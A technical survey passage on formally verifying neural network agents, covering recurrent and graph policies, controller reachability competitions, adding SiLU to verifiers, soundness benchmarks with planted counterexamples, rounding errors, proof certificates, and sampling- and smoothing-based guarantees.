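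In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) verified agents with recurrent ReLU networks and knew of no earlier method for such systems. They convert the recurrent network into an equivalent feedforward one for a fixed number of observations, then encode this network and the environment as a mixed-integer program. The environment must be linear or have a linear approximation. The method is sound and complete for the properties it checks, which have the form "after k steps, C is true" or "D becomes true within k steps, and C is true until then".

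They propose two ways to arrange the unrolled network. The first multiplies all the observations by their weights at the start and carries the results forward to the steps that use them. The second carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one at the step that uses it. In an example with four observations of two numbers each and a memory of three numbers, the first arrangement has 30 values across its hidden layers and the second has 24. The second is smaller whenever an observation contains fewer numbers than the memory.

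Both arrangements still grow with the number of steps. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) avoid this in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* by using invariants that can depend on time. In their example, a network adds each input x, which lies between −3 and 3, to its memory h, so h becomes ReLU(h + x). They ask whether the output, which equals the new h, can reach 16 within five steps.

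A limit on h must depend on the time step t to be an invariant, because h can keep growing. Before step t, h is at most 3(t − 1). This is true at t = 1, when h is 0, and remains true because each step adds at most 3. Jacoby and colleagues replace the memory with an ordinary input that must obey this limit, and add an input for t, which is the only increase in the network's size. With t at most 5, the output is at most 3 × 4 + 3 = 15, so the answer is UNSAT.

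Their tool generates candidate invariants from templates and uses Marabou to check that every step preserves them. If a candidate fails, or is too weak to prove the property, the tool adjusts it and tries again. On speaker-recognition networks, the tool was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling. They left the two most common recurrent layers, the GRU and the LSTM (long short-term memory), for later work.

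For those layers, some invariants follow from the formulas. A GRU's new memory, (1 − u)h + uc, is a weighted average of the old memory h and a candidate c between −1 and 1, so a memory that starts at 0 stays in that range. A verifier can therefore let each memory value vary between −1 and 1 and check a single decision. If the result is UNSAT, the property holds at every step of every run. A counterexample, however, may rely on memory values that never occur together.

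For an LSTM, a verifier also needs to bound the main memory c. At each time step, c becomes fc + ig, where the gates f and i are between 0 and 1 and g is between −1 and 1, so its magnitude can grow by up to 1. If the verifier can prove that f never exceeds 0.9, a memory that starts between −10 and 10 stays in that range, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The sigmoid and tanh functions inside these gates, and the products between them, still need the relaxations used for other smooth networks.

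More recent research covers wider classes of agents and properties. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, also uses mixed-integer programming to verify recurrent ReLU agents, but in environments that can respond to an action in more than one way. The method is complete for properties with a time limit and sound for properties without one. Completeness isn't possible for properties without a time limit because, even for feedforward ReLU agents in such environments, no algorithm can always decide whether the system will ever reach a given state.

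*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extends this work to groups of agents and to any property in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements using "always", "eventually" and "until". The framework includes state-space models, whose memory changes from h to Ah + Bx on input x. If the matrices A and B are fixed, this update is affine, so only the layers between memory updates add cases to the search, however many steps the verifier unrolls. Some newer state-space models compute A and B from the input, so the update again multiplies varying quantities.

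### Graph policies

In a graph network, each node has a list of numbers, which it updates in rounds of message passing. In each round, every node collects messages from its neighbours, combines them with its own numbers and applies an activation function. All nodes use the same weights.

Suppose three computing tasks form a chain, with the values 1, 2 and 3, and the update rule is

new value = ReLU(own value + 0.5 × sum of the neighbours' values).

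The new values are 2, 4 and 4. The step before the ReLU multiplies the old values by a matrix with the rows [1, 0.5, 0], [0.5, 1, 0.5] and [0, 0.5, 1], so for this chain the round is an ordinary layer. If a fourth task joins the end of the chain, the matrix gets a fourth row and column, and the third task's new value changes as well.

The weights define a different function for each graph, so a proof about one graph doesn't carry over to another. The number of ReLUs also grows with the graph. With 16 numbers per node and two rounds, the network has 320 ReLUs on a graph of 10 nodes and 3,200 on a graph of 100 nodes. Checking every graph is rarely possible, since there are about 35 trillion ways to connect 10 labelled nodes.

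Some bounds do hold for every graph. If all values start between 0 and 1 and no task has more than four neighbours, one round of the rule above gives at most 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, regardless of the rest of the graph. As with an invariant, analysing one copy of the rule is enough to cover any number of uses. The bound is loose because it assumes that every neighbour has the largest possible value at once.

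The best-known graph agent in this literature is the job scheduler Decima. It has only 48 neurons, but it applies its weights to many graph nodes. If all 48 neurons had to run for each node of a 100-node graph, the unrolled network would have 4,800 neurons.

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, developed a framework called vegas that can check both single decisions and sequences of decisions by schedulers of this kind. One property of interest is strategy-proofness, which means that users can't gain by misdescribing their jobs. Another is sharing incentive, which means that users do at least as well in the shared cluster as they would with a fixed share of their own.

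The vegas framework first replaces the scheduler with a simpler system that allows all of the scheduler's behaviour, and possibly more. If the simpler system has the property, so does the scheduler. If not, vegas makes the simpler system more precise and tries again. It also transfers proofs between queries, so work on one can help with another. Wu and colleagues report that vegas was significantly faster than previous methods on a state-of-the-art scheduler.

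NNV3 is a more general tool for graph networks. Tumlin and colleagues represent the possible inputs as a GraphStar, a star set that also stores the graph's connections. In the graph networks it supports, message passing between fixed nodes is affine, so NNV3 computes it exactly and relaxes only the ReLUs. The numbers attached to connections can also vary. GINE, one of the supported architectures, adds these numbers to the neighbour's values, which avoids multiplying two varying quantities.

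Tumlin and colleagues tested GraphStar on a standard model of an electricity grid with 24 nodes. The networks estimate the grid's voltages in place of a numerical solver, and the property to verify is that the voltage at each node stays within safe limits. They used three graph architectures with ten examples each, and let the power values at the nodes vary by 0.00001 to 0.01. They present the test as a demonstration that the method works, not as a study of how far it scales.

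Each of these networks makes one prediction about a grid rather than acting as an agent. The grid's connections also stay the same, whereas a scheduler's graph changes whenever a job arrives or finishes. Tumlin and colleagues list graph networks that change over time as future work. The closest precedent for verifying sequences of decisions by a graph policy is therefore still vegas.

### Policies that control physical systems

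A robot or aircraft moves continuously, but its policy usually acts at fixed intervals and keeps each command constant until the next decision. To verify the two together, tools bound the network's output at each decision, then bound every movement the physics allows before the next decision. They carry a set of possible states forward through time, so they don't need one large query containing a copy of the network for each decision.

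The main difficulty in verifying sequences of decisions is that errors accumulate. Suppose a policy sets u = −0.5x and the next position is x + u, so each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A tool that stores only intervals records that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 but not how u depends on x, so it bounds the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its bound is about 58. A useful tool has to track how the action depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, uses the technology behind α,β-CROWN to compute linear bounds on the network and combines them with Taylor models, which describe the physics as polynomials with an error margin.

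ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 results for neural network controllers. Four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. All the controllers are feedforward networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations and at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. Many were trained to imitate a conventional controller. The report describes reinforcement learning for only two benchmarks, navigation and docking.

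The table shows some of the results for three of the tools. A dash means that the report gives no result.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 | 50 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64, sigmoid | 50 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 of 64, ReLU | 30 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
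| Navigation, robust training | 2 of 64, ReLU | 30 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Docking | 2 of 256, tanh | 40 | Unknown | – | Unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the policy reacts continuously instead of at intervals, which can change the result. For example, the other three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into its target range in time, but immrax found that the same network fails to do so if it reacts continuously.

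The two navigation agents show how much training affects verification. They have the same architecture, and both were trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simple robot around an obstacle to a goal. The second agent trained on sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA verified the second agent about 180 times faster than the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

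In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres from its target in each direction and must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds. No tool has yet proved that it does, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. JuliaReach succeeded only with half the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which is calculated from the distance using squares and square roots. Mandal and colleagues studied the same task but replaced these with piecewise linear bounds computed from 400 directions, so that Marabou could accept the condition. They also started much closer to the target and trained a new controller, so their success with certificates doesn't show whether the competition's controller is safe.

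The other benchmark that no tool solved in full is CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 decisions, and the analysis loses a little precision at each one. CORA proved the property after the range of each of the four starting values was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

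The tools produced a definite answer for at least one version of every other benchmark, including counterexamples for some controllers that break their requirements. The 2026 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the answers were essentially unchanged. The main difference was that JuliaReach became faster.

These results all hold only up to a fixed time. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) shows how to remove that limit. Its method also carries sets of states forward, but at each step it checks whether the new set lies inside the sets already computed. If it does, the system can never leave those sets, which together form an invariant. If the invariant contains no bad state, the agent is safe forever.

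Whether this works depends on the shapes of the sets. In Bacci and colleagues' cruise control task, an agent follows another car that drives at a constant speed. Boxes are too coarse and soon include states in which the cars collide. Octagons are precise enough to avoid that, but they also record how far along the road the cars are. That distance keeps growing, so no new set fits inside the old ones. They designed a shape that records the gap between the cars but not their position on the road.

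They trained agents by reinforcement learning, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs (32 for the bouncing ball), and allowed 300 seconds for each proof:

| Task | Agents proved safe | Average steps until the sets closed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor noise | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
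| Cart-pole, a decision every 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, a decision every 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The figures for the ball come from the runs with boxes. In the third row, 17 agents were not shown to be safe when their sensors are slightly wrong, but some of them may be safe, because the answer is inconclusive when one of the computed sets touches a bad state. The result is therefore too weak to support Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that few of the agents remain safe under these errors.

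The cart-pole agents were easier to verify than the competition's CartPole controller, partly because the property was weaker. They had to keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright, but the cart could roll any distance. The competition's controller has to bring the cart and the pole almost to a standstill, with the cart within a millimetre of the centre of its track.

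## Adding a layer type to a verifier and testing that it is sound

When a verifier supports every operation in a policy network except one, adding that operation may take less work than retraining the policy. SiLU is a realistic example, because several robot policies use it and none of the main tools' published lists of supported operations mention it. The code for a new operation is often short. Making sure it is sound is harder, because a faulty bound can produce a false "proved" result that looks the same as a correct one.

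### SiLU, step by step

SiLU computes f(x) = x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Adding it to a tool based on bound propagation takes five steps.

When reading an ONNX file, the tool should recognise SiLU both as a single Swish node and in the older form, a sigmoid followed by a multiplication. It must also read the operation's settings. ONNX's Swish computes x·σ(αx), where α defaults to 1, so a tool that ignores α may verify the wrong function. Some tools read files in two stages, and both stages have to handle the new operation. For example, NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* recommends importing the file into MATLAB's network format and then converting it to NNV's.

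The tool needs ordinary code that computes f(x) for a given x so that it can search for counterexamples. The developer can compare its results with those of ONNX Runtime, which the annual verification competition uses as its reference.

**Bound it.** Given that x lies between l and u, the tool needs one line below the curve and one above it. A simple method works for any smooth function. Choose a slope k, then find the smallest and largest values of f(x) − kx on the range. If these are m and M, then

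kx + m ≤ f(x) ≤ kx + M.

The extreme values occur at l, at u or where SiLU's derivative, f′(x) = σ(x)(1 + x(1 − σ(x))), equals k. The derivative equals k at two points at most, so the tool checks at most four candidates.

For x between −1 and 1 and k = 0.5, the smallest value is 0 and the largest is about 0.23106, which gives

0.5x ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.232.

The upper constant has to be rounded up. With 0.231, the line would pass slightly below the curve at x = 1.

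Suppose the network then computes 3 − 2f(x), and the verifier wants a lower bound on the result. Because f(x) has a negative coefficient, the verifier substitutes the upper line and gets 2.536 − x, which is at least 1.536. The true minimum is about 1.538. With a positive coefficient, it would substitute the lower line. This sign rule is the same for every operation, so the verifier already implements it.

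Splitting the input range at x = 0 and drawing new lines on each half reduces the largest gap between the lines from 0.23 to about 0.06. The bounding code already accepts any range, so splitting only requires adding a rule for choosing where to cut. For leaky ReLU, the obvious place is zero, because the function is a straight line on each side.

To test the bounds, the developer picks many ranges, samples points in each one and checks that the curve stays between the lines. The ranges need to be varied because a mistake may produce invalid bounds on only some of them. For example, SiLU is convex only between about −2.4 and 2.4, so a tangent is a valid lower bound there but not everywhere. Code that always uses the tangent at the midpoint as the lower bound would pass every test inside that interval, but it would be wrong on the range from −6 to 0. At x = −4, the tangent at −3 has the value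 −0.054, which is above SiLU's value of about −0.072. The slope method with k = 0 gives valid bounds of −0.279 and 0 on this range.

Some tools automate such tests. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, checks for unsoundness by comparing sampled runs of the network with the bounds ACT computes, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues. NNV3's developers run automatic tests on every code change, including tests of the main bounding methods and reruns of established benchmarks (Tumlin and colleagues).

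### What different designs can reuse

auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, has a bounding rule for each operation and combines these rules for whatever computation graph it is given. A SiLU rule therefore works in a plain chain of layers, a residual block or a recurrent network. NeuralSAT and SuperSimple also use auto_LiRPA for their bounds, so they could benefit from the same rule, but a mistake in it would affect them too.

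Set-based tools need a separate rule for each type of set they use, because different types, such as zonotopes and star sets, store different information about the same inputs. NNV3 limits the extra work by giving all its star sets a common template: an anchor c (the centre), generators v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints Pα ≤ q on the generators' coefficients α.

To add SiLU, the developer represents each SiLU output y with a new coefficient. The bounds above require 0.5x ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.232, where x is an affine function of the old coefficients. The result is again a star set, so the rest of the analysis can continue unchanged.

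The template also adapts to new kinds of data. VolumeStar is the version for video. Its anchor is the original video, and each generator is an array of the same size that describes one way the video may change. If glare can brighten the same patch equally in all four frames of an Atari agent's input, a single generator describes the change, even though the glare affects hundreds of pixels. GraphStar stores the graph's connections along with the numbers attached to its nodes and edges.

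In ModelStar, the generators describe uncertain weights. Suppose a weight is 2 + α, where α lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and its input is fixed at 3. The product is 6 + 3α, which fits the template exactly. If the input also varies, as 3 + β, the product is 6 + 3α + 2β + αβ. The last term isn't linear, so the tool has to enclose it. This is why ModelStar is exact only when the input is fixed and a single layer has uncertain weights.

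ModelStar verifies networks whose weights can vary within set limits. This could be useful for policies stored with fewer bits, since rounding changes their weights slightly. Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. When the weights in one layer could change by 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images kept their classification. An earlier method proved this for 13 images. ModelStar covers fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers, but it doesn't yet model the integer arithmetic that some compressed networks use.

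Tumlin and colleagues write that to support a new kind of data, a developer fills in the template and directs each layer to the shared code. A new nonlinear operation still needs its own bounds, so the template saves less work when adding SiLU than when adding video.

A constraint solver such as Marabou 2.0 needs an encoding of the new layer's operation. Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 is easy to encode as two cases: either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0.1x. SiLU has no exact encoding of this kind, so a solver can start with one line that bounds it from above and one from below, then refine these bounds when it finds a solution that satisfies them but not SiLU itself.

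For example, the lines allow x = 1 and y = 0.5, although SiLU(1) is about 0.731. SiLU is convex between −1 and 1, so its tangent at x = 1 is a valid lower bound, and adding y ≥ 0.928x − 0.197 excludes this point without splitting. The lines also allow x = 0 and y = 0.2, which is above the curve. No single upper line can exclude this point and still be valid over the whole range, so the solver has to split at x = 0.

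| Design | What SiLU can reuse | What SiLU needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation on a graph (auto_LiRPA) | Combining rules across the graph, tightening bounds, branch and bound | Two lines for any input range and a rule for where to split |
| Star sets (NNV3) | Affine layers, linear programs, checking the output | New coefficients with linear constraints, plus a rule for each other set type |
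| Constraint solving (Marabou 2.0) | Linear solver and case search | An encoding and a way to exclude false solutions |

### What the file formats allow

ONNX can store most of the operations that agents use, but it has no formal definition of what each one computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write definitions for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date, according to Roy and colleagues. So developers have to rely on ONNX's documentation and on programs such as ONNX Runtime.

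*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, December 2025) announced the new format for properties. A query in this format declares each network's inputs and outputs, with their number types and shapes, and then lists the conditions they must satisfy.

Version 2.0 helps with recurrent policies, whose memory is an extra input and an extra output, because a query can declare the observation and the memory separately. Version 1.0 assumed one input and one output, so users had to merge the memory with the other inputs and outputs. To check two decisions, a query can declare the policy twice, state that both copies are the same network, and require the second copy's starting memory to equal the first copy's final memory. This unrolls the policy within the query, without changing the policy file.

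A query can also refer to values inside a network. For example, a user could check what action an agent takes whenever its image encoder's output lies in a certain region. The query identifies these values by their names in the ONNX file, so exporting the policy again may break the query. Inputs and outputs don't have this problem, because the format matches them by order instead of by name. But if a new export swaps two inputs of the same shape and type, the query will still look valid but mean something else.

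VNN-LIB 2.0 is also independent of any particular version of ONNX. It specifies only what it requires from a network format, such as the available number types and the function that each output computes, so it doesn't need a new version when ONNX adds an operation, as it did with Swish. However, all the networks in a query must use the same version of ONNX's operator set, so someone who wants to compare an old policy with a new one may have to export the old one again.

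VNN-LIB provides a Python library that reads a query in the new format and checks its types, so developers don't have to write their own parser. The library can also convert the query to the form used in earlier competitions, which lets older tools read the query if the earlier form can express its property.

Reading a query is only the first level of support. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 50 queries on one 2026 benchmark that existed only in the new format, and no other tool solved any.

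### Hidden counterexamples

The competition usually detects a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. This works poorly for new operations, because few tools support them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides networks trained to contain planted counterexamples. If a verifier reports that a property holds despite a planted counterexample, the verifier must have a bug.

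The planted counterexamples have to be hard to find, because many verifiers look for a counterexample before they try to prove anything. The researchers trained the network to misclassify the planted input, but only by a narrow margin, since a wide one would make the input easier to find. They also trained it to classify other nearby inputs correctly, including those found by recent attacks. Afterwards, they ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample that the attacks exposed.

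The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary queries, so that developers can't assume every property is false. Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with these false proofs:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 | Bug in auto_LiRPA |
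| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 7 of 20 | Same bug |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 | Same bug |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 4 of 20 | Same bug |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh | 10 of 18 | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 | Unknown |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither accepted the vision transformers. No verifier gave a false proof for the sigmoid networks, the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling.

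The bug was in auto_LiRPA's handling of average pooling, an affine operation that needs no relaxation. Average pooling has two settings, the size of the window and the distance it moves each time. auto_LiRPA treated these as equal, so that windows never overlapped, and gave no warning when they differed. Its developers have since fixed the bug, and both verifiers now include the fix. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool used Gurobi, but the cause remained unknown.

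A faulty operation doesn't always produce a false proof. One average-pooling network had ten hidden counterexamples, and neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT gave a false proof for any of them. Passing the benchmark is therefore fairly weak evidence that an operation is correct, especially if the verifier returns "unknown" on most queries.

The benchmark also becomes less useful as searches for counterexamples improve, because a tool that finds the planted input doesn't need to attempt a proof. The 2026 competition included a newer version with 60 queries about convolutional ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one, although the organisers' count doesn't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

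SoundnessBench has no networks with SiLU, layer normalization, recurrent layers or graph layers. Someone adding one of these operations to a verifier can train a small test network that contains it with the same method. If the test exposes a bug and the network is piecewise linear, DelBugV, a tool that Zhou and colleagues mention, can shrink the network while preserving the error, making the faulty code easier to find.

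### Problems with known answers

SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark, is built from logic puzzles whose answers are known in advance. Each puzzle is a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". A solution is a choice of true and false values that makes every clause true. Edoardo Manino, who designed the benchmark, generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, then turned each one into a ReLU network.

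The following construction matches the description in Ladner and colleagues. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 when the example clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of such terms, one for each clause, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

The inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the network needs a second output to rule out fractions. This output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The query is whether some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input exists only if the formula has a solution.

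In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer tool called Bright answered all 100 queries correctly. CORA answered 99 correctly and one incorrectly, and SuperSimple answered 65 correctly and 14 incorrectly. Every network has a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so these results are good evidence about how the tools handle ReLUs and splitting but no evidence about how they handle other activations.

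The vision transformer benchmark shows why verifiers should be tested on queries with known answers. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. The organisers gave ACT full points because no tool had found a counterexample, but the benchmark excludes queries with known counterexamples, so it rarely exposes a false proof. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar case from 2023, when Marabou reported proofs for the whole benchmark but the results turned out to be unsound. ACT's answers may be correct, but they need independent confirmation because its developers didn't enter it in SoundnessBench.

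### Rounding errors

A verifier with no programming mistakes can still give a wrong answer because computers round numbers. The usual 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0 instead of 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct result. Different machines may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs.

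Rounding affects both the verifier and the policy. Rounding errors in its calculations may make the verifier's bounds slightly too tight. The verifier can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as with the constant 0.232 in the SiLU example. Using 64-bit numbers makes the errors much smaller but doesn't guarantee that the bounds are valid.

Attackers can exploit the difference between the exact real-number arithmetic assumed in a proof and the policy's rounded calculations. Jia and Rinard, cited by Roy and colleagues, did this to networks that had passed verification. To cover the deployed policy, a verifier must also allow for every rounding error the policy can make. A user can request this guarantee in VNN-LIB 2.0 by declaring values as 32-bit numbers instead of "real".

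Rounding matters most when an output is very close to the limit. In a 2026 adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so each must have found at least one that contradicts a proof by α,β-CROWN. The organisers marked none of these answers wrong, presumably because the contradicting counterexample missed a true violation by less than the competition's tolerance of 0.0001.

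### Proof certificates

A proof certificate lets a separate program check a verifier's UNSAT answer without relying on the verifier being correct. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it only has to confirm each step of the proof, not find the proof.

In the earlier example, y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with a and b between −1 and 1. The proof that y never exceeds 2.5 splits into cases by the signs of a + b and a − b. Where both are positive, y = 2a, and the certificate gives 2 as the multiplier for a ≤ 1. This yields y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The full certificate lists the cases and their multipliers, and the checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the multipliers lead to a contradiction in each case. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

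Omri Isac and colleagues developed this method for Marabou in 2022. It covers affine operations directly and piecewise linear ones through splitting. It doesn't directly cover SiLU, tanh or softmax, because the checker would also need proof that each straight line used to bound the curve stays on the correct side of it. A developer could prove this once for a general bounding rule, and the checker could then confirm that the verifier had applied the rule correctly.

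Certificates are not yet routine in neural network verification. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production is tied to a specific verifier, so it can't be used to test most other tools. The VNN-LIB developers have received proposals for a standard certificate format, and the competition's organisers hope to eventually require certificates for UNSAT answers.

A certificate would not catch every mistake in a new layer. If the verifier misreads the window settings of an average-pooling layer and the checker relies on the resulting equations, the checker may accept a valid proof about the wrong network. To catch that mistake, the checker has to read the ONNX file independently.

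## What can be guaranteed when no verifier handles the network

There are some policies that no verifier can handle. The network may be too large, it may contain an operation that nobody can bound tightly, or its weights may be unavailable. Several methods still give guarantees in these cases. They only run the network and observe its outputs, so its architecture hardly matters, but each guarantee is narrower than a verifier's or applies to something other than the original network.

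### Sampling the inputs

Enough random tests can produce a guarantee. Suppose a policy makes a bad decision on at least 0.1% of the inputs in a region. The chance that m independent random inputs from the region all miss the bad ones is at most 0.999ᵐ, which drops below 0.1% at m = 6,905. After 6,905 tests without a failure, a user can be 99.9% confident that the policy fails on less than 0.1% of inputs in the region.

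Conformal inference applies the same reasoning to reachable sets, and NNV3's probabilistic mode uses it. Tumlin and colleagues describe a method with four steps:

1. Train a small surrogate network to imitate the original on the input region, and compute the surrogate's reachable set with ordinary sound methods.
2. Draw fresh random inputs, run both networks on them and record how far apart the outputs are.
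3. Sort these errors and choose one near the top of the list as the error limit.
4. Enlarge the surrogate's reachable set by the error limit, and check whether the result overlaps the violation Q.

For example, if the surrogate's output lies between 1 and 3 and the error limit is 0.2, the enlarged set runs from 0.8 to 3.2. If the property requires the output to stay below 3.5, the answer is UNSAT.

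*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the guarantee. If the limit is the ℓ-th smallest error from m samples, a new input's output falls inside the set with probability above 1 − ε. The confidence in this guarantee is 1 − F(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. If the limit is the second-largest error, 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence requires at least 9,230 samples.

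Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on TinyYOLO, an object detector from the 2023 verification competition, using three properties picked at random from the benchmark's 72. With 9,230 samples per property, the method returned UNSAT for all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds each. This shows that the method runs on a network of this kind, but three properties are too few to show how often it succeeds.

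The surrogate keeps the set tight because its errors are usually much smaller than the outputs. But when Hashemi and colleagues let more of the image vary, the sound analysis of the surrogate ran out of time or memory. They replaced the surrogate with a "clipping block", which needs no training. It builds a convex shape around many sampled outputs and clips the network's output to that shape.

Whichever version a user chooses, the guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. It doesn't cover the worst case. An attacker can search for inputs in the remaining 0.1%, and unusual situations can also produce them.

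Small failure rates also add up for an agent. The humanoid policy described in *HALO* makes 50 decisions a second, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one bad decision every 20 seconds on average. Successive observations depend on each other and on the agent's earlier actions, so they aren't independent samples from a box of inputs. One remedy is to treat a whole simulated run as one sample. The guarantee then applies to the share of runs that fail, provided that real conditions match the simulator.

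### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing covers the worst case, but only for small changes to one observation. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapted it from image classification to agents trained by Q-learning. The network in such an agent estimates the total future reward for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The smoothed agent makes many copies of its observation, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and averages the network's estimates across the copies before choosing.

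Two similar observations produce almost the same collection of noisy copies, so the averages can't change quickly, whatever the network computes. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed agent's action stays the same for every change to the observation of length at most

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

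where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 1, the radius r is (0.84 − 0.25)/2, or about 0.29.

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an Atari agent with 28,224 pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.29 covers a change of 0.29 in one pixel. If all pixels change equally, the radius covers a change in each pixel of less than half of one brightness level out of 255.

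The guarantee applies only to the smoothed agent, so the operator has to deploy that agent and run the network many times for each decision. Nobody knows the range of the network's estimates in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a large set of states and clip any values outside it. They also compute the averages from samples, so the radius holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

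More noise increases the radius directly, but it also brings the averages closer together and can make the agent play worse. A σ of 1 was tolerable in Freeway. In Pong, a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the agents. With the same q₁ and q₂ as above, that range would give a radius below 0.01.

CROP can also give a lower bound on the total reward of a run. An extension of its radius formula gives the actions an attacker could force at each step. In a deterministic environment, a search through all the resulting runs finds the lowest possible reward. For some agents on Freeway, this bound equalled the reward under a real attack across a wide range of attack strengths. On Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for very weak attacks.

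### Replacing the policy with a simpler one

Retraining a policy with ReLU still leaves a neural network to verify. A more drastic option is to replace the network with a simpler model trained to imitate it, such as a decision tree. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the ball's speed is below 2, to choose an action, so a solver can treat it as a short list of cases with linear conditions.

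*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate the network. In each round, VIPER runs the current tree in the environment, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the examples collected so far. After many rounds it keeps the best tree. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, so the tree doesn't use nodes on states where the choice barely matters. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, while an older method without these weights needed 7,967.

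| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees matched the networks on the three easier tasks and lost about 4% of the reward on the hardest. The teacher's architecture made no difference. The Pong network used images, while the tree used a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. Somebody has to supply those numbers, though, and a tree that tests single pixels would probably be of little use.

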